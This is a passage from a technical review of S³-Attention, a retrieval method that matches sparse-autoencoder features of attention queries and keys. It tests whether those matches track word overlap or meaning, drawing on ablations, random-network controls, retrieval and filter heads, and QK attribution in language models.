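On HotpotQA, retrieval with S³-Attention's features tends to find the answer where BM25 does. Features that mostly record words would explain this overlap, but so could features that track meaning, which would often succeed in the same places because passages about a subject tend to use its vocabulary. The two possibilities are easiest to tell apart at layer 0, where it is clear what a match can depend on.

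### What a match at layer 0 can depend on

At layer 0, unrotated queries and keys depend only on the token. Suppose a contract contains the clauses "The tenant must give the landlord notice" and "The landlord must give the tenant notice", and the question is how much notice the tenant must give. The clauses consist of the same seven tokens, so they get the same seven layer-0 scores in a different order, and these scores can't favor the clause that answers the question.

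Layer 0 can still link different words whose vectors are similar. It may also fail to link a word with itself, because queries and keys come from different matrices and the query for "notice" need not share features with the key for "notice". Ma and colleagues think that shallow layers work much like a word-matching retriever. Testing this would take little compute, since Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of only 128,256 tokens. One could encode each token's layer-0 query and key, then count how often a token's query overlaps most with its own key.

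The training data also favor features for individual words at this layer. Wikitext-2 has a vocabulary of about 33,000 words, so the layer-0 SAE was trained repeatedly on at most a few tens of thousands of different keys. If the dictionary has 131,072 features, it could give each key its own feature.

### How much do the deeper layers add?

Ma and colleagues tested retrieval with layer 0 alone and then added the other three layers one at a time. The scores are again F1, or ROUGE-L for GovReport:

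| Model and dataset | Layer 0 | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qasper | 21.41 | 21.56 | 22.34 | 22.75 | +1.34 |
| Llama, NarrativeQA | 15.56 | 14.67 | 14.88 | 16.53 | +0.97 |
| Llama, MultiFieldQA | 45.74 | 45.81 | 45.86 | 45.41 | −0.33 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 27.84 | 26.31 | 26.42 | 26.35 | −1.49 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 18.73 | 19.00 | 19.16 | 19.26 | +0.53 |
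| Mistral, GovReport | 16.59 | 16.90 | 16.99 | 16.73 | +0.14 |
| Qwen2, 2WikiMQA | 15.14 | 16.56 | 16.83 | 16.04 | +0.90 |
| Qwen2, Qasper | 20.35 | 19.01 | 19.44 | 20.21 | −0.14 |

They conclude that deeper layers consistently improve results on complex tasks, and that layer 0 works well when a task depends on exact words. The table hardly supports this. Their main example of a complex task is Qasper with Llama, but on the same dataset Qwen2 does slightly better with layer 0 alone. The largest loss is on HotpotQA with Llama. They attribute this loss to noise in "purely lexical tasks", although HotpotQA is one of the multi-document datasets on which they expect features to help most.

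The average change over the eight rows is +0.24 points. If the standard error is again about 2 points per dataset, it is about 0.7 points for the average, so the deeper layers might add nothing or a full point. A layer with no information about context does seem to achieve most of the full method's score on these tasks.

We can't infer that the deeper layers also match words, because they could select quite different passages that happen to be equally useful. Ma and colleagues always include layer 0, so they never show how the deeper layers perform alone. Running layers 12, 16 and 29 without layer 0, and reporting how far the selections overlap, would be much more informative than another set of F1 scores.

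The ablation must have used a different setup from the main experiments, because its four-layer version should be the same method but scores differently. On HotpotQA with Llama it scores 26.35, compared with 41.28 for features alone and 47.07 for the hybrid, while on Qasper it beats both. Ma and colleagues don't say whether the ablation included BM25 passages. If it did, BM25 would have raised the layer-0 scores and hidden much of what the deeper layers change.

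If layer 0 is enough, the method needs much less computation. A layer-0 index requires only a table of the features of each token in the vocabulary, so it can be built without running the model over the text. For the same reason, the method would no longer be an account of how the model processes text.

### The published cases

Ma and colleagues' best evidence that the matched features track meaning comes from the question "Which film starring Tom Hanks was directed by Steven Spielberg?" An embedding retriever gives its highest similarity, 0.751, to a general biography of Hanks, and only 0.635 to the sentence about *The Post*, the film that answers the question. The feature scores are close to zero throughout the biography and peak at "The Post" and "Pentagon Papers".

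This is hard to explain by repeated words, because a word index would give points to "Tom" and "Hanks" in a biography of Tom Hanks. It is also odd for S³-Attention, because a layer that worked like a word index should give those names points too. Either layer 0 does not match these names with themselves, or the plotted scores omit or obscure its contribution. Separate curves for each layer would show which explanation is right.

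In other cases, the peaks fall on words from the question. One question asks which Finnish driver drove the McLaren MP4/11, and the peaks are at "McLaren", "Finnish" and "Circuit". Another asks who stars in *Tainted*, and two peaks are at "starred". The McLaren peaks do pick out the constraints in the question (team, nationality, racing), as Ma and colleagues say, but BM25 would also pick out two of the three by matching words.

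Some of the peaks are harder to connect with the question:

| Question | Peaks | Ma and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which country has Alsa Mall and Spencer Plaza? | "Coat", "entrance" | A cultural symbol related to India; a part of a mall |
| Is Capital Cities or Tweaker in the pop genre? | "new", "local" | Pop music's newness; its distribution |
| When was Erik Watts' father born? | "Born", "Stephen" | Birth; a link to the father's name |
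| Which record did Harold Davis once hold that Usain Bolt holds now? | "Olympic", "afa" | Bolt's events; a term from track and field |

The third reading is wrong, because Erik Watts is a wrestler and the son of the wrestler Bill Watts. "Stephen" also peaks in a case about the band Deftones, where it is the first name of the guitarist Stephen Carpenter. Perhaps some features respond to names regardless of the question, though two cases are too few to tell. The readings for "Coat", "new" and "local" look like explanations made after seeing the peaks, and with enough ingenuity one could connect almost any word to almost any question.

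The fragment "afa" could be the end of "Asafa", the first name of Asafa Powell, who held the 100-meter record before Bolt, though without the surrounding text this is a guess. If so, the features linked a question about Bolt's record to another sprinter through a fragment that also occurs in "Mustafa". Layer 0 could hardly produce that link, because its features don't encode which name the fragment belongs to. This would be better evidence of matching by meaning than the pairs that look more obvious.

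The match for a question about ribosomes is more ambiguous. The question asks what consists of large and small subunits with two types of RNA, and the features peak at "osomal", from "ribosomal". BM25 would miss this match because "osomal" does not occur in the question. But layer 0 could find it through a fixed association between "osomal" and "RNA", so the lack of shared words does not show that the match depends on context.

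The Deftones question can also be answered by matching words, without matching meaning. It asks which California band has been called "the Radiohead of metal", and Ma and colleagues present it as a case where embedding retrieval fails and the features succeed. *Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era* (2026), which arranges a text as a tree and selects parts of it, used the same question. The source text contains the phrase "the Radiohead of metal", and selecting parts by words alone led to the right answer in all three runs.

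Ma and colleagues say in an appendix that these cases are only correlational, but their main text describes the model in the Tom Hanks case as attending to the causal evidence. They also say the examples are representative rather than cherry-picked, but even a random sample would need a comparison. One could score the same text with an unrelated question and see which peaks remain, or show readers only the peak tokens and have them pick the right question out of ten. If readers shown "Coat" and "entrance" pick the question about malls far more often than one time in ten, those tokens are connected to the question.

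### Readable features in models that have learned nothing

Another reason for caution is that SAEs find features with sensible labels even where a model has learned no meaning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained Top-K SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which left the copies unable to predict text. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, which removed even the identity of the words.

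To score the features, Llama-3.1-70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones where the feature activates. In the larger models, features from random copies scored about as well as features from trained ones. Only the control with scrambled words scored near chance.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how many different tokens activate each feature. A feature that activates on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rises with depth in trained models but stays low in the random copies, so the random copies' features mostly stand for one or a few tokens. A random network preserves information about which token it received, and an SAE can recover that information as a feature with an accurate label.

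SAE features of trained models may still be meaningful despite these results. Heap and colleagues suggest that the SAEs may describe a random network faithfully, since it does perform a simple computation. They also found a larger difference between the scores of trained and random models in the smallest models, and they cite earlier work in which such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found a modest gap between trained and random models in how accurately simple classifiers could use the features to detect properties such as sentiment. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 0.879 with an SAE on a feed-forward layer, 0.876 with the layer's own neurons, and 0.837 with the neurons of a randomly initialized model. The words alone apparently provide much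 of the information such a classifier needs.

A good control for S³-Attention would replace the trained query and key matrices with a single random matrix, used for both the question and the text at layer 0. Every repeated token would then have identical features on both sides, and tokens with similar embeddings would share some, so the retrieval would work like a word index that also matches some synonyms. If the trained matrices did no better, the model's attention would have contributed nothing to the selection. Randomizing the query and key matrices independently would be a weaker control, easy to beat because even repeated words would share features only by chance.

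The entropy measure could also help test whether the features that a question shares with its best passages at layers 12, 16 and 29 each activate on one word or on several words with a common meaning. Someone would still have to look at the words, because the scrambled control in Heap and colleagues' experiment had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone would not show that the words share a meaning.

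### Setting off a feature by inserting words

A more direct test is to add the suspected words to a text that lacks the supposed meaning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind S³-Attention, ran this test on features that are supposed to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 residual-stream features that best separated worked-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into the ordinary text, for example three single tokens or one sequence of three.

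Between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the insertion. In the main experiments, which used three models, 23% to 66% responded strongly, meaning that the insertion raised their average activation by at least 0.8 standard deviations. A feature that seemed to represent reflection may therefore respond mostly to words such as "wait".

They tested 248 of the remaining features using another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. In up to ten rounds per feature, Gemini proposed an explanation of what activates the feature, wrote texts that contain no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrased real reasoning in ways that should not activate it. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

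The figures probably make the features look worse than they are. The 45–90% range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and is based on each feature's strongest response to any of several insertion methods. To pass the second test, a feature must withstand a determined search for exceptions, and many useful concepts would fail that test too. Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could mix word cues with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning could be spread over many features. No outside group seems to have published a reply yet.

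They also suggest why sparse features would favor words. Suppose a vector contains a fixed cue, such as a recurring word, and a meaning that varies with the phrasing and is spread evenly over 400 directions. If the cue and the meaning each have length 1, the meaning has a strength of only 0.05 in each direction. Even if an SAE has a feature for every direction, keeping the top 128 preserves the whole cue but only 127 of the meaning's 400 components, or 32% of its squared length. The cue's activation is also 20 times that of any other feature. S³-Attention counts a query feature in proportion to its activation, so such a cue would have a great advantage before rarity is taken into account.

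Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this model is stylized. A real SAE could learn one feature for a frequent combination of directions. Their experiments also concern single features, while S³-Attention sums the matches of many. A sum over a hundred features that each respond to particular words could still track meaning quite well, just as a reader can often tell what a text is about from a list of its words.

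The insertion test would be easy to adapt. For the question about the notice period, one could add two sentences to the contract. "The notice board is repainted once per rental period" repeats words from the question but doesn't answer it, while "Either side may leave after telling the other ninety days ahead" answers it in different words. If the features match the question more strongly to the first sentence, they are matching words in this case. With a few hundred such pairs, one could measure how much each shared word adds to the match and whether layers 12 and 16 make this mistake less often than layer 0. There is some reason to expect that they do, since Ma, Liang and colleagues found that in Gemma-3-4B the features of middle layers depended less on particular tokens than those of early or late layers.

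### Benchmarks without shared words

The question-answering tasks in LongBench do not control for shared words, but *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) does. Like similar tests, it hides one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text, but its question and needle share almost no words. The needle might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden, so answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

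Llama 3.1 8B, which Ma and colleagues also used, scored 76.7% on short texts but only 14.2% at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The difficulty persists in newer models. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nemotron-3-Nano answers 1.0% of the questions correctly when it reads the full text at 128,000 tokens.

Later benchmarks build on this design. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses NoLiMa's needles in texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters and requires the model to cite the needle as well as answer, so a lucky guess does not count. In some versions, a second needle agrees with or contradicts general knowledge. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tests whether a distant passage can change how a model interprets an expression when the nearby words suggest another reading. It separately tests whether the model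 can still recover the passage, to distinguish failing to find it from finding it but not using it.

Ma and colleagues tested S³-Attention only on LongBench, and no one appears to have run feature matching on any of these benchmarks. The closest experiment, by Kinderman and colleagues, uses the raw keys and queries of Nemotron-3-Nano without an SAE. They split NoLiMa texts into chunks, averaged the keys in each chunk and the queries in the question, and ranked the chunks by the dot product of the two averages. This method found the needle more often than chance using untrained layer representations.

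The result is more impressive than it may sound. The dot product of two averages is the average of the dot products of all pairs, so a single good match has little effect on the score. In a chunk of 140 tokens, increasing one key's dot product with the average query by 10 raises the chunk's score by only about 0.07. If some signal survives the averaging, individual keys probably contain more of it.

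But the signal may not depend on the question. A needle about a named character stands out from the surrounding text, and heads that generally attend to names would favor it whatever the question. Ranking the chunks with the wrong question would show how much of the result is independent of the question. It is also unknown whether an SAE would preserve the part that does depend on it, since a sparse code trained on Wikipedia articles might drop rare matches between unlike words.

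Kinderman and colleagues' full method raises accuracy at 128,000 tokens from 1.0% to 24.83%, which shows that a model can use its own representations to find evidence without shared words. However, the method uses the residual stream instead of keys and queries, and it trains a small set of extra vectors and weights for retrieval. It also places the passages that BM25 ranks highest before the question when it forms its retrieval queries. The gain is therefore weak evidence about what untrained matching of key features could achieve.

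### When the model itself matches words

Language models themselves evidently rely on words shared between a question and the needle that answers it. Modarressi and colleagues found that models did better on NoLiMa when the question and needle were given words in common, and worse when an added irrelevant sentence repeated a word from the question. Some attention heads do little besides match repeated words. Whether feature matching can find NoLiMa's needles by meaning is therefore the wrong standard for an account of the model's own retrieval.

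A faithful index of such a model would often match repeated words rather than meaning. If an irrelevant sentence draws the model's attention, the index should select it. If Llama misses most needles at 32,000 tokens because its heads do not attend to them, an index that finds them all would work better for search but explain the model's behavior less accurately.

The comparison has to be between the index and the model's attention, on passages where attention and shared words come apart:

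| Passage | The model attends to it | The model ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares words with the question | A word index and a faithful index both select it | Only a word index selects it |
| Shares no words with the question | Only a faithful index selects it | Neither selects it |

Most passages in ordinary benchmarks probably fall into the top left or bottom right cell, where the two kinds of index agree, so LongBench scores are weak evidence of whether the matched features track meaning or repeated words. The cases about Tom Hanks and "afa" might belong in the bottom left cell, but Ma and colleagues don't report whether the model attended to those tokens.

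NoLiMa's short texts would supply good passages for that cell, since Llama answers about three quarters of those questions correctly and can't do so by matching words between the question and the needle. S³-Attention's usual 40 excerpts would cover an entire text of this length, so the test would have to compare rankings of positions instead of selected passages. The added sentences that repeat a question word would help fill the top right cell when they don't distract the model. A feature index that followed the model's attention in both cells would track more than words, even if most of its features stood for words.

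## Which heads do the retrieving, and what do they match on?

Researchers can find the heads responsible for retrieval without an SAE. They record where each head attends while a model looks something up, then switch off the most likely heads and check whether the model still finds the answer. An explanation of retrieval based on key and query features should hold for these heads and fit what is known about how the heads match queries to keys.

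### Heads that copy from the text

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence, called the needle, in long, unrelated texts and asked a question that the model could answer only by repeating it. In one needle, the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Each time the model generated a token of the needle, they checked whether a head's highest attention weight was on that same token in the text. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that passed this check. They averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted every head above 0.1 as a retrieval head.

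Only about 3–6% of heads met this threshold, and roughly half to three quarters scored zero. When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Switching off random heads lowered scores much less. With only some of the retrieval heads off, a model might still mention the sandwich but leave out the park, and with more of them off, it gave a different, made-up recommendation. The effect was smaller on more ordinary questions, such as those about recent news articles, where the F1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 fell by between 9.2% and 23.1%.

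However, the retrieval score measures copying, and a head can copy a needle without using the question to find it. Induction heads copy by matching the current token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. When the model has just written "Dolores", an induction head attends to "Park", the token after the earlier "Dolores", and helps to copy it. The key at "Park" must therefore contain the information that the previous token was "Dolores". A head in an earlier layer supplies this information.

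If a needle has ten tokens that occur nowhere else in the text, the model needs the question only to find the first one. An induction head could copy the other nine and get a retrieval score of 0.9. Some retrieval heads may therefore only match repeated tokens, and we couldn't tell this from their scores.

### Heads that respond to the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, a different group from the one behind *CSR*, measured how much attention the question itself pays to a relevant passage. For a question q and a passage p, a head's score is

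score = (1/|q|) Σ_{i in q} Σ_{j in p} weight(i, j)

where |q| is the number of tokens in the question. This does not require the model to copy anything, so it can also detect heads that find a passage by its meaning. Seventy questions about long chat histories were enough to select the heads.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models Ma and colleagues used, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 copying heads, though two random sets of 32 from 1,024 heads would share just one on average. Switching off the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while switching off the 32 copying heads did much less damage. This is what one would expect if copying heads often just continue a passage that other heads have found. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the difference was clear when 16 heads were switched off but smaller with 32.

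Zhang and colleagues then used attention to rank the passages of chat histories with about 115,000 tokens. They subtracted the attention each passage received when the question was just "N/A", which corrects for passages that attract attention whatever the question is. The table gives the share of relevant passages among the top five with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Passages ranked by | Recall |
|---|---|
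| BM25 | 57.5% |
| 16 random heads | 59.8% |
| All heads | 73.2% |
| 16 copying heads | 81.5% |
| 16 query-focused heads | 85.6% |

The selection of heads did not depend much on the chat data. Heads selected with questions from a different dataset, Natural Questions, reached 83.9%. The better passages also raised answer accuracy to 59.5%, compared with 48.8% for BM25's top five.

Given these results, the model's queries and keys evidently contain enough information to beat word matching on at least some tasks. S³-Attention's features alone led to worse answers than BM25 with the same language model, although on different datasets. S³-Attention may lose that information through its choice of layers, the SAE, the merging of heads or the overlap rule.

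A model that finds the relevant passages may also fail to use them well. Llama-3.2-3B found 86.1% of the relevant passages within its top ten, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 found 88.3%. With those passages, the small model answered 48.6% of the questions correctly and the large one 63.3%.

### Is there a fixed set of retrieval heads?

Work from 2026 supports the causal role of retrieval heads but makes it less plausible that each model has one fixed set. The cleanest result from switching heads off comes from *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), which reports that masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 reduced accuracy on a needle test from 100% to zero, while masking 87 other heads had no effect. The texts had at most 4,096 tokens, so this result provides little evidence about very long contexts.

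*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) covers longer contexts in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both text and images. The heads it identified at different context lengths overlapped only partly. But masking the heads found at 8,000 tokens still reduced accuracy at 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, to 9.1% for text and zero for images.

The active heads also change while the model writes its answer. Wu and colleagues had already found that 12 heads in a version of Llama-2-7B were active in every test, while weaker ones responded only to particular tokens or contexts. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) finds that the set of active heads changes considerably from one generated token to the next. Removing the heads active at a given step severely impaired the model, and other heads could not replace them. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found heads in Qwen and Gemma models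 that attend to the record the model is about to mention in its reasoning, and ablations showed that these heads help generate it.

S³-Attention selects its excerpts once, using only the queries of the question. If the question is "When was Erik Watts' father born?", those queries may match "Erik Watts" and "born", but they cannot match "Bill Watts" unless the model learned in training who the father is. A model given the full text can find the father's name first and then match on it, either in a later layer or while generating its answer. S³-Attention does not encode the queries from that second step.

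A head that attends to the right place does not necessarily retrieve useful information from it. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranked heads in vision-language models separately by how well they attend to a target image and by how much recoverable information about it they write into the residual stream. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings.

### Filter heads match on a condition

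Retrieval heads are defined by where they attend, which leaves open what they match on. The answer is clearest for filter heads. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied these heads, mainly in Llama-70B, in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They gave the model a list of items and then asked it, for example, to find the fruit. At the last token before the answer, certain middle-layer heads attended to the fruit.

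To test whether the queries of these heads encode the condition "is a fruit", Sen Sharma and colleagues copied them into a second prompt, which had a different list and asked for a vehicle. If the queries carry the condition, the model should now pick the fruit from the second list. Changing one head was often too weak because other heads counteracted it, so they trained a mask to select a small set that worked together. They found 79 heads this way, less than 2% of the total, using only types of objects. They then tried the same heads on other conditions:

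| Condition | Cases in which the model followed the copied query |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| Profession of a person | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Nationality of a person | 50.4% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% |

Copying the queries of 79 induction heads instead never made the model pick the intended item. Since "fruit" and "apple" share no letter pattern or word piece that would help, the retrieving heads must match on meaning, and their failure on rhymes is further evidence of this. These heads were also necessary for selecting an item, since switching them off reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while accuracy was 99.6% with random heads switched off. But accuracy on counting the matching items only fell to 89.8%, so the model must be able to count them in another way.

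The keys carry the properties of the items. When Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the query and also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases. S³-Attention lacks this kind of evidence.

Two of S³-Attention's simplifications look fairly harmless for filter heads. First, it processes the question separately from the text. A filter head's query still works when copied to a prompt with a different list, even one in another format or language, and copied queries were effective in 80% of cases when the original list contained no matching item. But those queries came from prompts that contained some list, so a question with no text before it would be a harder test. Second, S³-Attention leaves out the rotation that encodes position. Sen Sharma and colleagues copied queries from before the rotation, and the heads seemed largely insensitive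 to position.

Whether the question comes before or after the list matters much more. When it came first, copying the queries had almost no effect. Further experiments indicated that the model checks each item against the question as it reads, marks the ones that match, and at the end retrieves a marked item without checking it again. S³-Attention builds its index before it has the question, so its keys cannot contain such marks. Even features that described those keys perfectly would not explain how a model retrieves when the prompt begins with the question.

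### Retrieving what belongs together

Many questions require finding something that belongs to a named person or thing. After reading "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", a model can say what Tim loves only if it has connected "Tim" with "tea". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways to make this connection. The positional mechanism finds the fourth pair because Tim is in the fourth pair. The lexical mechanism finds the pair that contains Tim. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" that the model has already obtained through "Tim".

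They separated the mechanisms with a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Ann. They copied the residual stream at the last token of this prompt into the first one, in a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

| Mechanism | What the copied vector carries | Answer in the first text |
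|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

"Pie" could also result from copying an answer the model had already computed, so they ran a separate test to confirm the reflexive mechanism.

Earlier studies used short lists and mostly found the positional mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups and found that this mechanism dominates only near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms became more important. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to, as if the position were stored only approximately. The pattern held across nine models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model combining the three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the language models'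 predictions.

The reflexive mechanism exists because tokens can only draw on earlier text. To answer "Who loves tea?", the lexical mechanism would need the key at "Tim" to contain "tea", but "tea" comes after "Tim". The model therefore has to find "tea" first and get from it a pointer back to "Tim".

This matters for a method that reads the question without the text. "What does Tim love?" contains Tim's name but not the fact that he is in the fourth pair, nor a pointer to "tea", so only the lexical one of the three mechanisms can work with such a query. S³-Attention's features may therefore depend on shared words more than the model's own retrieval does, because the question's queries lack what the model would have learned from the text. That may be good enough for selecting excerpts, since an excerpt around "Tim" will usually include "tea". It is a more serious problem for explaining how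 the model gets from "Tim" to "tea".

The copied vectors came from the residual stream, so the experiment does not show how queries and keys encode these signals. Lee and colleagues have since identified binding features in the queries and keys of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as well as the categories they found in filter heads.

### Does S³-Attention use the right layers?

Ma and colleagues cite retrieval heads and query-focused heads as evidence that a model's internal signals can locate relevant text. But they do not report whether the layers they chose contain such heads, and they leave indexing specialized heads to future work. Besides the four layers in Llama, they use layers 0, 7, 23 and 29 in Mistral and layers 0, 6, 19 and 26 in Qwen2. They attribute the choice to a "saturation analysis" and refer to their ablation for it, but the ablation tests no other layers.

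A rough estimate suggests that most retrieval heads lie outside the layers where S³-Attention has SAEs. Even if all 32 of Llama's top query-focused heads were in the middle 12 of its 32 layers, an even spread would put only about five of them in layers 12 and 16. Layer 0 cannot use context. Layers 12 and 16 may still be sensible choices, since filter heads are concentrated in the middle layers of Llama-70B. But Gemma-2-2B starts retrieving bound entities after layer 18 of 26. That would correspond to about layer 22 in Llama-3.1-8B, and S³-Attention has no SAE between layers 16 and 29.

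These proportions are only a guide, because the location of retrieval heads differs between models. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval scores correlated at more than 0.8 between a base model and its variants, but at less than 0.1 between model families. The layers should be chosen separately for each model. For Llama, computing Zhang and colleagues' score for every head and counting the high-scoring heads in each layer would be enough.

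Merging heads could hurt retrieval as much as choosing the wrong layers. In the ranking of chat passages, using all heads instead of the 16 best reduced recall from 85.6% to 73.2%. S³-Attention merges the heads of each layer into one list of features, so the signal from a single good retrieval head is mixed with that of 31 others. Ranking passages by the ordinary attention of all heads in the four chosen layers would measure how much recall S³-Attention loses through its choice of layers and heads, separately from any loss due to the SAE.

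### Models with a learned indexer

In models with a learned indexer, a feature account would have to cover two stages of matching. *LiteTopK* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the indexer used in DeepSeek-V4, the GLM-5 family and several other recent models. It has its own queries, one for each of its heads, and a single key per token. Its score for an earlier token s is Σ_j w_j · max(0, q_j · k_s), where w_j is a weight that depends on the current token. The main attention can use only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. Features of the main keys cannot explain why the other tokens receive no attention, so an SAE would also have to encode the indexer's keys and queries. If two indexer heads have weights of 1 and dot products of 3 and −5, the score is 3, not −2, because the cut-off at zero prevents a mismatch in one head from cancelling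 a match in another. A feature account therefore has to add up contributions within each indexer head before applying the cut-off. Merging the heads first, as S³-Attention does, would give the wrong score.

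## How can attention be explained with features of the residual stream?

Attention heads often match things that differ, such as a country with a city, but feature overlap explains attention only by the features that a query and a key share. Features of the residual stream are better suited to describing such matches because they describe each token before the head turns it into a query or a key. The head's matrices then determine which features match.

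### Dividing a score among pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed QK attribution to complete their attribution graphs, which trace how features in one layer contribute to later features and to the model's answer. Earlier graphs treated attention weights as fixed and so could not explain them.

For QK attribution, they trained an SAE on the residual stream of each layer. To explain why a head at position i attends to an earlier position j, they pair every active feature f at i with every active feature g at j and compute the pair's contribution to the attention score:

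contribution(f, g) = a_f c_g (W_Q d_f) · (W_K d_g) / √d

Here a_f and c_g are the activations of the two features, and d_f and d_g are their decoder directions. Together with terms for the SAE's offset and reconstruction error, the contributions add up to the score. Because W_Q and W_K are different matrices, a feature active at both positions may raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose W_Q maps a "Spain" feature to (2, 0), while W_K maps the same feature to (−1, 0) and a "Paris" feature to (3, 0). With activations of 1, "Spain" in the query contributes −2 to the dot product when paired with "Spain" in the key, and 6 when paired with "Paris".

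These contributions explain a head's attention even if the head has no influence on the answer. To find the heads that matter, Kamath and colleagues compute head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to the link between a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i in the next layer:

loading = a_s a_t (d_t · W_O W_V d_s) · weight(i, j)

The term in parentheses measures how strongly the head's value and output matrices turn the source feature into the target feature. Suppose both activations are 1. If one head has an attention weight of 0.9 on "Sally" and this term is 0.1, its loading is 0.09. Another head with a weight of 0.4 and a term of 1 has a loading of 0.4, so its attention is more important to explain.

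Head loadings would be hard to compute if the source and target features were many layers apart, because information can pass through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. With an SAE at every layer, each link crosses only one attention layer. But links through the feedforward layers are then no longer linear, so explanations of them may apply only to the prompt being studied.

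### The cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the Aunt Sally example, the model copies "Sally" in two stages. First, attention heads add to the token "Sally" the information that it follows "Aunt". They do this by matching "first name" features at "Sally" with "title preceding name" features at "Aunt", which also activate on words like "Mr." Later, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys ended the copying.

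In the French example, the model completes a prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). Certain heads turn features for "small" into features for "large", and "opposite" features in the query help determine when these heads attend. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the key had a similar but weaker effect.

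In one example, a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended and offers the options 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C). The attention heads that lead the model to answer "B" match "correct answer" features in the keys of that option. Part of the match comes from the query's offset, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the query contains. The tendency is stronger when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test the role of these features, Kamath and colleagues weakened them on option B and added them to A or C. They regard the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation of that role. No word in the prompt marks 1945 as correct, so a search for repeated words could not reproduce this match.

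In another case, the model must answer whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another group does when it does not fit. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads respond to whether 18 + 5 = 23 is correct. In this case, a feature for numbers that differ by 5 is active at "23" and matches the "5". The model does not seem to compute the sum first.

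These interventions give QK attribution much stronger support as an explanation than S³-Attention's matches have, since nobody has tested those matches by removing features. But the evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and Kamath and colleagues do not expect the heads to play only these roles in other texts.

### What the attributions leave out

QK attribution explains the score between one query position and one key position, but how much the head attends to that key position also depends on the scores of all the others. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for those positions too, including negative ones, but they have to look for the important attributions by hand. If a head attends to a definition when there is one and otherwise to the nearest heading, the attributions for the heading alone would not reveal this rule.

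Reconstruction error can also hide part of an explanation. In the multiple-choice example, the "correct answer" features seem to combine information about 1945 with information from the question about the end of the war. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how this happens, because much of the input from other tokens was in the part of the residual stream that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The basic formula also leaves out rotary encoding. If a text mentions several people with titles, a name should attend to the title just before it, and the features described above do not explain how. Kamath and colleagues expect the method can be extended to rotary encoding, but they left the role of position in this example to future work.

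### From one prompt to a head's general behavior

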